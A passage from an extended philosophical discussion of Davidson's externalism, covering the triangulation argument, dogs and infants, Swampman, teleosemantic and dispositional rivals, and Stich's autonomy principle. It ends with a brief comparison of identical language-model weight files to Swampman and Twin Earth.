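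Ludwig thinks this premise may be too strong. Having a concept is an ability, and we judge which concepts someone has by what she can do, not by how she became able to do it. So a creature that was ready to converse, but had never met anyone, might already have the concept of error. It might also be enough if the creature only seemed to meet other speakers, as in a vivid illusion. Barry Stroud had raised this difficulty in 1968 for transcendental arguments in general. If the premise is weakened in both ways and the rest of the argument is sound, the argument shows that thinkers must have a language, but not that they must ever have spoken to anyone. The shared-world condition, however, requires actual dealings with another creature.

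Ludwig mainly disputes the claim that only communication gives the concept of error a use. Suppose a walker thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees a small withered tree in the same place. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, since a man could have been there earlier and a tree could be there now. But she also believes that withered trees don't take root in two minutes and that men don't turn into trees. To be consistent, she has to give up one of these beliefs, and the sensible one to give up is that there was a man. Ludwig notes that she could do this without having the concept of belief. But if she does have it, she can use it to recognize that her earlier belief was wrong, and she doesn't need to communicate with anyone to do so because, like the surveyor, she took both sightings herself.

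A defender of Davidson could apply Verheggen's point about lone creatures and say that a lone creature's second look is no real check on her first, since she judges both by her own standards. This is close to Wittgenstein's worry about a language that only one person understands. But the same worry applies to a second opinion. Davidson says that if he wonders whether he has judged Basil's thoughts fairly, he can ask Sebastian, but he will again use his own standards to understand Sebastian's answer. Elsewhere he compares the standard that speakers set for one another to the metal kilogram kept at Sèvres. When that object defined the kilogram, it made no sense to check whether it weighed one. He says that asking a third or fourth person gives us "just more of the same".

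If a third opinion adds nothing new in kind, Davidson must explain why a second opinion differs in kind from the walker's taking another look at the hillside. Unlike her earlier self, other people can contradict her. But the tree also stays a tree when she would rather it were a man, and that seems enough to teach her that wanting or believing something does not make it so.

Ludwig also objects that, even if a second thinker is necessary, the walker might find one without sharing a language with it. If she sees a dog barking up the wrong tree, she can compare its view of where the cat is with her own. Davidson would deny that the dog has a view, but he can't rely on that denial here because it rests on the claim he is trying to establish, that thought requires language.

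Ludwig calls the claim that only communication can give believers the concept of truth the crucial premise, and the argument does depend on it most. If it is false, believers may still need the concept, but they won't need one another to get it. Davidson supports the premise with the surveying analogy and his inability to think of an alternative, but the hillside example looks like one.

### Dogs and infants

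A more familiar objection to the claim that every believer must have the concept of belief is that dogs and small children seem to believe things without having any view about beliefs.

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm says that anyone watching would think the dog believed the cat had gone up the oak, and would very probably be right. Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and perhaps the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Can it think of the oak as a tree at all if it doesn't know that trees grow, need water and burn? Davidson admits that these questions suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without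 language.

Ludwig replies that human words may be too precise for the dog. He borrows Davidson's comparison with temperature scales. Several English sentences may describe the dog's state equally well, just as different scales can record the same temperature. The description will then be rough, but the dog still has a state to describe.

Davidson accepts that talk of beliefs and desires helps us explain what animals do. He compares us to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and can explain a missile's path only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person might be justified, but he would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. Yet Davidson grants that many animals are far more like us than missiles are in the range of their behaviour, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do. The comparison shows that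 we could be mistaken about dogs, but it gives us little reason to think that we are, because we know a better explanation for the missile's path and don't know one for a dog's behaviour.

Davidson's interpretivism doesn't supply a reason either. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that he would readily interpret a silent person's behaviour, and that people share much of that behaviour with other animals. For instance, animals' choices about where to look for food are often close to optimal by the standards of decision theory. She allows that speech may be the best evidence of belief, but sensible behaviour can also be evidence of belief without being proof of it. Doctors likewise take a rash as evidence of Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

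Whether infants are a counterexample depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief, and Roskies argues that Davidson's case relies on shifting between different answers. On a demanding answer, a creature must understand that others can be wrong about the world. Psychologists usually test this with a story in which a girl puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and someone moves it to a box. Asked where she will look for it, most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is, while most five-year-olds say the basket. If passing this test were necessary for having beliefs, most three-year-olds would have none, though they can tell you where they think the marble is. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that they grasp false beliefs much earlier, before they can talk. Psychologists disagree about those results, but the results would not help Davidson either, because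 infants would then have the concept without language.

A less demanding answer is that the creature needs only some grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seemed. Three-year-olds plausibly have that, but an animal that corrects its own mistakes might have it too, and then language no longer looks necessary. Roskies also considers an intermediate answer, that the creature must be able to attribute mental states to others. She concludes that the evidence from children and animals counts against the argument on each reading. But she also notes that recent work by the psychologist Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of this evidence, so it is less settled than her conclusion suggests. In *Davidson’s Master Argument*, a section of the same paper, she adds that the common-cause argument doesn't require an interpreter to have the demanding concept.

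Davidson's reply about babies is that we lack the words to describe a half-formed mind, so we borrow the ones we use for adults. This is a fair point about a six-month-old, but it is much less persuasive for a three-year-old who argues about where the marble is. He would do better to say that the older child has the less demanding concept and learned it by talking to people. He would then need the claim about communication to explain why an animal could not learn it some other way.

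*Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, Ulrike Pompe-Alama's commentary on the paper, raises the possibility that the concept of belief matters for reflecting on one's reasons and justifying what one does, but not for having beliefs. The dog could then believe that the cat is up the oak without being able to ask itself whether that is true. One could still keep part of Davidson's view by holding that asking such questions requires a history of conversation, though Arthur would be a counterexample to that too if he spent his fifteen minutes as Weiss supposed.

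## Would an exact duplicate with no past have thoughts?

Swampman is the natural test of the history condition because, unlike Arthur, he has company but no past. The story takes up one paragraph of "Knowing One's Own Mind", an address that Davidson gave in 1986 and published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

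Davidson says there is still a difference. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and it can't know their names or remember his house. It can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning, "or any meaning at all". Davidson doesn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts.

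Retellings often leave out a footnote to this passage, where Davidson claims no originality for the example because Stephen Stich had already used a very similar one to argue that psychology can ignore a person's past. Davidson also denies suggesting that "an object accidentally or artificially created could not think". His verdict applies only to a new Swampman, which "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history, after which it will make sense to say that it is remembering things or talking about them.

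Davidson thought the Swampman example made Putnam's point more directly than Twin Earth does. The two Oscars have different pasts, but they also live on different planets. Swampman has a body identical to Davidson's and lives in his house among his friends, so only the past could explain any difference between their thoughts.

In the same essay, however, Davidson says that his argument for externalism needs "no science fiction or thought experiments". It rests on his claim that direct exposures to things must anchor thought and language at some point. In *Externalisms*, a paper for a 1996 conference, he argues for the same view without Swampman, by considering how someone learns a word. A teacher may think she is passing on a meaning that the word already has, but for the learner the sound is only now acquiring one. We would misinterpret the learner if we assumed that the sound had any meaning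 for him apart from how he learned it.

Swampman makes the same sounds as Davidson but never learned them. Davidson concludes from his theory that Swampman has no thoughts, and doesn't offer this as evidence for the theory. But the theory is false if this conclusion is false, so people who find the conclusion absurd still have a reason to reject the theory.

### Origin and history

A common complaint about Swampman is that it shouldn't matter how a thinker came to exist. Davidson agrees. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), he considers what we could take away from a person and still have a thinking creature. It wouldn't matter if engineers had built the creature, or what it was made of. If he discovered that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. Size and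 shape would matter only if they got in the way of communication.

Lightning strikes again, hitting a rotten log, and produces another double of Davidson. He says we might refuse to call it a person, but it would be hard to say why its accidental origin should prevent it from thinking. He immediately adds that it would not think, because it has no history. A creature can't have a thought about "stars or squid or sawdust" unless the thought traces back causally to appropriate samples.

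A factory-built machine could acquire the right kind of history by interacting enough with people and things. A newborn baby has a normal origin but almost no history. Swampman has an adult's skills, but on its first day it has as little history as the baby.

Davidson's two statements of the history condition don't quite match. In the 1990 essay he says that a thinking object "must have learned a great deal". After a month in the house, Swampman has opened the doors, slept in the bedroom and talked to visitors about the roof, but it hasn't learned to use the word "house", because the lightning gave it that ability from the start. The footnote implies that it now means something by the word anyway. If so, Swampman needed contact with houses, but its ability to use the word didn't have to come from that contact. This requirement is much weaker than having learned the word from houses, which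 the rest of Davidson's account, with its children and teachers, seems to require.

### Losing memories and losing all thought

Davidson first says that there are things Swampman can't remember and then that it can't think, but these are separate claims. Remembering a house requires having come across it before, so even a vivid image in Swampman's head is not a memory of Davidson's house, just as nobody born after the American Civil War can remember the war. Philosophers who think that Swampman has thoughts can accept that it doesn't remember the house.

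Suppose Swampman says, "I painted that door last spring." Davidson painted it, and Swampman didn't exist last spring. We would naturally say that Swampman is wrong, which implies that it has a belief about the door. Its lack of real memories gives us no reason to deny it thoughts, since people with false memories have beliefs too. Davidson has to avoid saying that Swampman is mistaken about its past, because on his view a new Swampman has no beliefs.

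Proper names are a harder case. When Swampman says "Putnam", no causal chain links the word to Hilary Putnam. Jackman, in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, suggests that the name might then work as "Prometheus" does for us. "Prometheus" refers to nobody, but we can still use it to express thoughts. That seems right, and it means that Swampman could have thoughts of a kind even if none of them were about a particular person or place.

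The next cases are general words such as "house" and "table", followed by arithmetic and logic. It is hard to say which samples Swampman would have to encounter before it could think that seven and five make twelve. Davidson moves from denying that Swampman can mean "house" to denying that it has any thoughts because he claims that all thought rests on direct contact with things. If Swampman has had no such contact, it can't have arithmetical thoughts either. Someone who doubts that claim could agree with Davidson about the friends, the names and even the word "house", and still hold that Swampman can add.

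In the 1990 essay, Davidson seems to say that Swampman would lack feelings as well as thoughts. His reason is that a thought has to trace back to samples of what it is about. But this reason doesn't apply to sensations such as an itch, which isn't about anything. His argument therefore doesn't show that a newly formed Swampman would feel no pain if it put its hand on a hot stove.

### What would an interpreter make of Swampman?

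Swampman also causes trouble for Davidson's interpretivism, which ties having thoughts to being interpretable. An interpreter who knew nothing about the lightning might find that Swampman says "table" when there are tables around, takes the word back when she shows it that what it called a table is a crate, and gives sensible reasons for what it does. She would understand it as well as she would have understood Davidson. Ludwig and Ernest Lepore pointed out this conflict. Either the interpreter has to know about Swampman's past, or being interpretable is not enough for having thoughts.

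Davidson seems to accept that an interpreter has to know about the past. In "Turing's Test", another 1990 essay, he discusses Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine thinks by questioning it through a terminal. He objects that the questioner sees too little, and imagines instead that the questioner can watch the machine deal with things. Davidson says that if the machine uses words just as the questioner does, whether the questioner can tell what it thinks depends on how long they can watch it.

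Davidson explains why with the example of a man who grew up among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. The man learned to call them "dogs", and when he meets a real dog he calls it a "dog" too. His present responses match ours, but his word applies to cogs, so he has made a mistake. An interpreter who looked only at how he responds now would misunderstand him. With people, we can usually assume that anyone who says "dog" when dogs appear has had dealings with dogs. Swampman's friends wrongly make the same assumption about his use of "house".

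This makes Davidson's position consistent, but it changes what interpretation involves. The interpreter who worked out what "raton" meant watched a speaker, some mice and one or two squirrels, but she never looked into how the speaker had learned the word. Her evidence was incomplete if she also has to rule out that he had a past among cogs, or no past at all.

Davidson has a partial answer, because interpretation takes time. He says we can understand even the mind of an artefact if we watch it "long enough for some history to be observed". An interpreter who starts from nothing can't understand Swampman's first sentence. She needs weeks of observation and correction, during which Swampman deals with tables and mice, often together with her. So anyone who interprets Swampman from scratch interprets a creature that has acquired a history.

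But this leaves the first day unexplained. Suppose that on its first evening Swampman says "Please pass the salt", takes the salt and puts some in its soup. Two months later, her work finished, the interpreter looks back at her notes from that evening. She would surely translate the sentence as a request for salt. Jackman argues that we interpret everyone this way. We use what people say later as evidence of what they meant earlier, because we assume their words keep the same meaning unless we have reason to think otherwise. He concludes that we may credit Swampman at once with the thoughts Davidson would allow it only after some months.

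Davidson would have to say that the sentence meant nothing on the first evening and came to mean something later, although Swampman's ability to use it never changed. He could add that the sentence acquired its meaning gradually, since he thinks a child becomes a thinker by degrees. But the child learns to do more with her words as they acquire their meanings, while Swampman can already do everything Davidson could.

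Davidson doesn't say in the footnote how much time Swampman needs. In *Externalisms*, he allows that a child may need to hear a word only once to go on using it correctly, as long as the teacher is pointing at the right thing and the child grasps that she could be wrong. By that standard, Swampman might mean something by "table" during its first meal with friends. The verdict would then be less shocking but also less informative, because almost any creature that lives among people and things would soon have the history it needed.

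### Functions that depend on the past

Other philosophers use biology to argue that Swampman has no thoughts. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood, while the noise made no difference. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. The selected function of a trait or state is what it is for, as determined by the past effects that explain why it was kept or copied. A stopped heart still has this function, which is why we can say something is wrong with it.

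Teleosemantics explains content by selected functions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) gives the usual example, a frog whose brain, eyes and tongue evolved the function of catching flies. Suppose a signal in the frog's brain triggers its tongue whenever a small dark speck moves across its view. Frogs inherited this signal because the specks were often flies, and catching them fed the frogs' ancestors. So the signal is supposed to occur when there is a fly. If someone rolls a lead pellet past, the signal occurs when it isn't supposed to, and the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Philosophers dispute whether the signal is about flies, food or small dark things, which is Davidson's problem of width again. Selection can also happen during the frog's own life, if learning preserves a response because it worked.

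A frog assembled by lightning would flick its tongue at the same specks. But no past success would explain why it had the signal, so the signal would have no selected function and could not misfire. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher with a theory of this kind, made the point by imagining a storm in a junkyard that produces a duplicate of his Toyota, except that one needle on the dashboard doesn't move as the tank empties. In his own car, that needle would be a broken fuel gauge, but nobody put the duplicate's needle there to show how much fuel was left, so it isn't broken.

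Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, described a chance duplicate in 1984, three years before Davidson published his. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she says that Swampman is abnormal in two ways. It has no personal development, which concerned Davidson, and no evolutionary ancestry, which mainly concerned her. Without ancestry, she argues, none of its organs works properly or improperly, except relative to what an observer wants from it. If a cannibal could make good soup from its brain, making soup would be as much the brain's function as thinking. An activity with no purpose can't go wrong, so Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, and Millikan concludes that it doesn't think at all.

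Millikan and Davidson therefore disagree about whether Swampman would have thoughts a year after it appeared. Davidson would say it does, while Jackman lists Millikan and Karen Neander, who also defended teleosemantics, among the philosophers who would say it still doesn't. Other teleosemantic theories are less strict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Nicholas Shea accepts only that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

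### Is Swampman one of us?

Millikan takes seriously the suspicion that this dispute is only about words. William James described campers who argued over whether one of them had gone round a squirrel. He had walked round its tree, but the squirrel had moved round the trunk so that its belly always faced him. He went round it in the sense of being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the campers see this, they have nothing left to argue about. In ordinary thinkers, the right brain, the right behaviour and the right past occur together. Swampman has the brain and the behaviour but not the past, so perhaps we can choose whether to call what it does "thinking".

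Millikan replies that some groupings are better than others. She calls a group a real kind if we can learn about the rest of its members by studying a few, and if there is a good reason why this works. You can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherited their genes from common ancestors and similar pressures have kept them similar. Human beings form a real kind in the same way. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because their bodies match molecule for molecule. But you and Swampman don't, she argues, because you share no ancestry and your bodies don't match. Human psychology is the study of the human kind, and beliefs and desires are also historical kinds, so she concludes that Swampman has none.

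An obvious reply is that what we know about people would also apply to Swampman. If humans salivate at the smell of food, then Davidson does, and so does his duplicate. Millikan accepts this reasoning, but she says that we reach the conclusion by logic, by way of Davidson, and that nothing in nature connects Swampman's reflexes with ours. If we didn't know that Swampman was a duplicate of a person, we would have no good reason to expect human reflexes from something that had formed by chance in a swamp.

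This shows that Swampman isn't human. Neander similarly says that biologists define species by descent and that philosophers shouldn't redefine them. But that doesn't settle whether Swampman thinks, unless only members of our historical kind can have beliefs. Taken alone, Millikan's argument about kinds would also seem to exclude intelligent creatures that had evolved on another planet, since they would share no ancestors with us. Her argument about functions is stronger because it doesn't exclude such creatures, whose organs would have selected functions of their own. It depends on whether a belief can be true only if its owner has equipment that is supposed to produce true beliefs. When Swampman says "There's a bus coming" and steps back as the bus goes by, it seems to have got something right, whether or not its brain has a function.

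David Papineau, a defender of teleosemantics, thinks that such impressions carry little weight. Chemists found out what water is by studying water, not by consulting intuitions about what else might have counted as water. He thinks a theory of content should likewise be judged by how well it explains the thinkers that actually exist, all of which have pasts. But teleosemantics doesn't yet explain actual thoughts as well as chemistry explains water, and until it does, imaginary cases are among the few ways to compare it with its rivals.

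### Could dispositions do the work of a past?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it obvious that Swampman thinks much of what Davidson does, for instance that it's Wednesday and that water is wet. In a passage that Jackman quotes, Fodor says that "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would if Swampman came across some, and Fodor thinks this is enough for the word to mean water.

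Fodor can say that Swampman has thoughts, but he has to give up Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth. Oscar would say "water" if someone secretly moved him to Twin Earth and handed him a glass of XYZ. If what he would say there also counts toward what his word means, the word applies to XYZ as well as H2O. Davidson keeps Putnam's verdict and denies that Swampman has thoughts.

Jackman thinks we can accept both that past use affects what a speaker's words mean and that Swampman's words have meaning. When we interpret people, we give more weight to what they have actually applied their words to than to what they are disposed to apply them to. On Twin Earth, Oscar is disposed to call XYZ "water", but he has called H2O "water" for years. His past use counts for more, so his word applies to H2O. Swampman has the same disposition but no past use that conflicts with it, so its word applies to the water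 around it.

This exposes a gap in Davidson's argument. The example of the man who grew up among cogs shows that the past outweighs present dispositions when they conflict, but it doesn't show that dispositions settle nothing when there is no past. Similarly, a will overrides the legal rules of inheritance, but those rules still apply when someone dies without a will.

Jackman also argues that what anyone's words mean depends partly on their dispositions. Suppose that everything magenta on Earth has one surface texture, and that magenta things on another planet have a different one. Travellers from Earth call those things "magenta", and we wouldn't say they were wrong. Their past use of the word fits the colour and the texture equally well. They mean the colour because they are disposed to go by how things look. Davidson should welcome this, because his own point about width is that any set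 of past causes has endless properties in common.

Jackman is less convincing about a second duplicate, which forms 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He accepts that it couldn't think about Berkeley but suggests that it could think about toasters, because anything that did a toaster's job would count as one. To think about toasters, though, it would also need the concepts of bread and toast, and it will never come across bread or toast. Davidson's demand that thought be anchored somewhere is persuasive here, although the duplicate could still have thoughts about the rocks and the sky.

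Jackman's appeal to later use also has an odd consequence if we take it literally. Suppose a second bolt of lightning destroys Swampman on its first night. Then the interpreter has no later use to help interpret Swampman's earlier words, and whether Swampman asked for salt at dinner would depend on whether lightning struck afterwards. It is better to say that Swampman's dispositions at dinner are enough, and that its later behaviour would only have revealed them.

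Millikan argues that dispositions can't settle what Swampman's words are about, because what it is disposed to say depends on the situations we put it in. Suppose its word "rabbit" is about rabbits because it would say "rabbit" if it met one. It would also say "rabbit" if it met a convincing mechanical rabbit, so we have to exclude places full of those. It might fail to recognize a real rabbit without glasses, so we have to decide whether it may have glasses, or even a telescope. If we count only normal conditions, Millikan asks what is normal, and for whom. She can tell a viola from a violin by sight up close but not from thirty feet away, because she trained her eye in particular conditions. Swampman never trained its eye, so she thinks nothing makes some conditions normal for it.

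This is a serious difficulty for Fodor, who has to say which possible situations count without mentioning anyone's past. But Millikan's examples don't support her claim that dispositions put no limits at all on what Swampman's words refer to. The cases about glasses and mechanical rabbits show only that the limits are vague. Swampman would not call the Eiffel Tower a rabbit in any of these situations, so they don't show that "rabbit" might just as well refer to it. A past doesn't remove the vagueness either, because a person's past uses of a word include mistakes, and somebody has to say which uses those were. Millikan has her own account of how history determines this, but it relies on selected functions, not on the simple record of past contact that Davidson describes.

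### How far to trust the verdicts

Some critics think the story is too strange for us to learn anything from it. Millikan passes on a biologist's objection that molecules such as haemoglobin can't form just from the right ingredients colliding, because they need long chains of reactions in the right order. She adds that physicists allow that processes can in principle run in reverse, so a swamp might slowly assemble Davidson from the materials into which his body would have decayed. But such a Swampman would still be running backwards once complete, with its cells growing younger and light coming out of its eyes. She offers this as comic relief. These objections make Swampman less likely, but they don't show what a past contributes to thought.

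*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, a paper from the University of East Anglia, offers a different objection. It argues that the thought experiment fails because it neglects two of its own details, that Swampman appears suddenly and that it appears in a different place from Davidson. The objection has some merit. Davidson was standing near the tree when the lightning struck, but Swampman is standing where the tree was. If it moved exactly as he would have, as the story says it does, it might step round a tree that is no longer there. But the light reaching its eyes would soon correct its movements, as happens when people wake up in a strange room. Davidson could drop the claim about identical movements and still ask whether Swampman has thoughts.

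Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, report a survey of 886 people from more than 100 countries, recruited by advertising a free personality test. About nine in ten had no training in philosophy. In one version, 404 participants read that scientists had scanned them and built an exact physical duplicate, molecule by molecule, without copying any soul or other non-physical part they might have. The other 482 read about an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain. All participants rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The table gives the average ratings for four of these statements.

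| The duplicate would... | Physical duplicate | Android |
|---|---|---|
| think | 5.21 | 5.05 |
| understand English | 5.46 | 5.81 |
| give meaningful replies in English | 5.14 | 5.39 |
| have memories of past events | 4.39 | 4.78 |

On average, people agreed that the physical duplicate would think and understand English, contrary to Davidson's verdict. Of the 25 statements about the physical duplicate, the one about memory received the lowest average rating, not far above the neutral score of 4. So people seem to distinguish between losing one's memories and losing the ability to think. But they disagreed a lot, with ratings typically about two points above or below the average.

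Some of Sytsma and Snater's participants may have given the duplicate a low rating for memory because they think of knowledge as separate from the body, not because the duplicate had no past. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* describes a study in which people judged which of a person's traits would appear in a replica of the body. Those who located a character's perceptual experience in her brain were more likely to expect the replica to have traits unrelated to knowledge, but there was no such pattern for traits related to knowledge. The paper's explanation is that people tend to think of knowledge as separate from the body.

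Davidson distrusted imaginary cases, so a survey probably wouldn't have changed his mind. He could also point out that the survey's duplicates differ from Swampman. The scientists copied the brain of someone who had learned "house" from houses, so the duplicate has the word because of that person's dealings with houses. Swampman matches Davidson only by coincidence, so nothing Davidson did explains why it says "house".

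## If a missing history changes no behaviour, does it matter?

Swampman does whatever Davidson would have done. We can explain why it opens a door or asks for the salt using only the present state of its body and what is in front of it, so its missing past seems to explain nothing. If having beliefs depends on having a past, beliefs may not explain much either.

The American philosopher Stephen Stich argued along these lines nine years before Davidson published the Swampman story. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), he asked whether a science of behaviour has any use for the ordinary concept of belief.

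### Stich's replicas

Stich begins with his principle of psychological autonomy, which is that a theory explaining behaviour should mention only properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica. This rules out the person's past and her relations to her surroundings. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He believes it, but if the person who told him was only guessing, he doesn't know it. He would have written the same answer if he had known it, so Stich concludes that psychologists can ignore the difference between knowing something and merely believing it. Stich treats remembering similarly, as an inner state combined with a fact about the past.

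Stich argues that what a person believes depends on more than their inner state. Suppose he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and someone then makes a replica of him. If asked whether they have tasted that wine, both say "Yes, I have." Stich's belief is true, but the replica's is false because it has never tasted any wine. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief. So he and his replica have different beliefs, even though they share every property that a psychologist may use to explain behaviour. Stich's belief about the wine therefore can't be part of a scientific explanation of his answer.

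This replica has false beliefs, whereas Davidson holds that a newly created Swampman has no beliefs at all. Stich's argument works in both cases because it requires only that a person and a replica differ in their beliefs.

Stich's assumption that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief is open to question. If two candidates each believe "I will win the election", we naturally say they believe the same thing, though at most one of them is right. Stich admits this in an appendix and relies instead on a theory that belief is a relation to something, such as a proposition, that is itself true or false. A reader who rejects that theory can say that Stich and his replica believe the same thing about themselves.

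But another of Stich's cases doesn't depend on the word "I". In 1700 an ancestor of his hears from someone he trusts that lizards dissolve in water. The ancestor's double on Twin Earth hears a story that sounds the same. No lizard dissolves in H2O, but some on Twin Earth dissolve in XYZ, so the ancestor's belief is false and the double's is true. Anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict about "water" will find it hard to say these two men have the same belief.

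Many philosophers expected psychologists to find laws connecting beliefs and desires with actions, because everyday explanations of this kind work so well. When a man hears his lottery number on television and rushes to the phone, we explain his action by saying that he believes he has won and wants his money. In 1978, Stich claimed that many everyday explanations could not be turned into laws, which removes much of the reason for expecting any. He didn't claim to have shown that there are no such laws.

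Stich went further in a 1983 book subtitled *The Case Against Belief*, arguing that a mature science of the mind would do without belief. Marras explains that this argument relies on the claim that our ways of sorting beliefs are vague and depend on the context and the observer. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich recalls his example of Mrs T, who was shocked as a young woman when President McKinley was assassinated. In old age she lost her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die. Stich thinks we would no longer say she believed that McKinley was assassinated, because the rest of her beliefs had become too unlike ours. Davidson would probably agree about Mrs T, since he thinks one belief requires many others, but he would not agree that this is a reason to give up talking about beliefs.

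### Fodor's psychology of inner states

Jerry Fodor accepted much of Stich's argument but wanted to keep the concept of belief. He thought of the mind as a kind of computer that works on inner symbols. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes his claim that mental processes have access only to "formal (nonsemantic) properties" of those symbols. A pocket calculator adds 7 and 5 in the same way whether someone is counting sheep or euros. Similarly, if Oscar and his double have the same inner symbols, they will go through the same mental processes, whichever liquid the symbols are about.

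In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) concluded that psychologists should study inner states without regard to anything outside the thinker. He thought that a psychology of people's relations to their surroundings would have to wait until other sciences had finished describing those surroundings. This seems too strict, since biologists learned a good deal about how animals drink before chemists knew the composition of water.

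The inner states still need some kind of content to count as beliefs, and Fodor's candidate is the narrow content that Oscar and his double share. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, contrasts it with ordinary content, which philosophers call broad or wide and which differs between the two men. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor treats narrow content as a rule that yields a broad content once we add the thinker's surroundings. The word "here" works similarly. It follows one rule everywhere, but picks out Paris when spoken in Paris and Rome when spoken in Rome.

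Fodor said he would grant Stich "everything except what he wants". Critics replied that nobody can say what a narrow content is, because describing one with the word "water" already refers to H2O. Stich thinks a vocabulary for describing narrow contents could be devised, but he objects that psychologists who sorted thoughts by narrow content would be unable to state many of the generalizations they need.

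Davidson and Swampman can also share a narrow content without this settling whether Swampman thinks about anything, because the rule's result depends on which surroundings it is applied to. If these are the surroundings in which a thinker learned the word, a new Swampman has none, and the rule doesn't yield any thought about water. If they are the present surroundings, Swampman can think about water at once, but Oscar's word would change its meaning as soon as he landed on Twin Earth.

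### Davidson's reply and the sunburn

In "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson discusses Fodor and Stich, who both distinguish beliefs as we ordinarily identify them from purely inner states and think that science should deal with the inner ones. Davidson thinks we don't have to choose between the two, because a belief is a state of the body that can be identified in either way. In principle, we could describe it without mentioning anything outside the body. We can also identify it by what caused it, as we do when we call it a belief about water.

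Davidson's comparison with sunburn is a good model for this. A doctor who sees only the skin can't tell a sunburn from an identical burn with another cause, but she could diagnose "sunnishburn", Davidson's name for that condition of the skin whatever caused it. He introduces the comparison later in the essay for other purposes, first to argue against Putnam's claim that meanings aren't in the head, and then to raise a problem about self-knowledge.

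The sunburn example also helps us assess Stich's argument. Suppose one woman burned her shoulders on the beach and another got exactly the same burn from a lamp. Both wince when they put on a shirt. The first woman's sunburn made her wince, because the skin condition that made her wince *is* a sunburn. But it would have hurt just as much if the sun had played no part. Stich could accept all this and say that a science of wincing should study sunnishburn. We need the concept of sunburn for other questions, such as why the skin under the first woman's straps is still white and whether she should stay in the shade tomorrow.

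Questions about what people do can also depend on the past. When Davidson walks through his front door he is going home, while Swampman, making the same movements, is entering a house for the first time. To explain why someone went *home*, we have to mention more than the present state of his body. Several of Stich's critics, including Burge, deny that psychologists should consider only what a person and a replica share. Stich could answer that the basic explanation is the one that explains the movements, and that the rest concerns the past. That may be right for some purposes, but most people who ask why a man went home are not asking about his movements.

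Davidson agrees with Stich that the concepts of belief and desire don't fit into a comprehensive system of laws like those of physics. He calls the everyday theory that uses them "a bit freestyle" but indispensable. He can imagine a science of human thought and action without it, but he can't think what would make such a science interesting. In a note, Stich exempted Davidson from his original argument because Davidson holds that beliefs cause actions even though there are no laws stated in terms of belief. Stich thought this view idiosyncratic.

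Stich later came closer to Davidson on whether psychologists can do without belief. In *Replies to Critics*, he says he knew too little in 1983 about research on how people form judgements and how children come to understand minds. He counts this research as real science, and it seems to use the ordinary notion of belief, though he adds that a closer look might show otherwise. This supports Davidson's claim that we need to talk about beliefs, but not his claim that beliefs need a past. A psychologist who studies how people judge risks could test Swampman and get the same results as from Davidson.

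### Two files with the same weights

Engineers store a trained language model as a file of weights. Two identical files, run on the same software with the same settings, produce the same probabilities for the next token after any passage. The generated texts may differ because the program usually picks tokens partly at random, but not because of where the files came from.

Swampman's counterpart would be a file that a random number generator happened to write. For a small model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of getting one particular file is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs because its weights result from the original's training.

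Twin Earth gives us identical files without such a coincidence. Suppose the libraries of the two planets held exactly the same texts in 1750, and someone trained a model on each library with the same program and starting weights, producing identical files. Both models might output the sentence "Lizards dissolve in water", following the story in the books. If each model's words meant what they meant to the people who wrote its books, one model's sentence would be false and the other's true. Stich's argument would then apply to the models as it does to his ancestor and the ancestor's double. Whether a model's words can get their meaning in this way is a separate question.

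In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in a language model. They take five conditions on representation from existing theories. The model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect its output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have come about through a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, counting training as a kind of selection.

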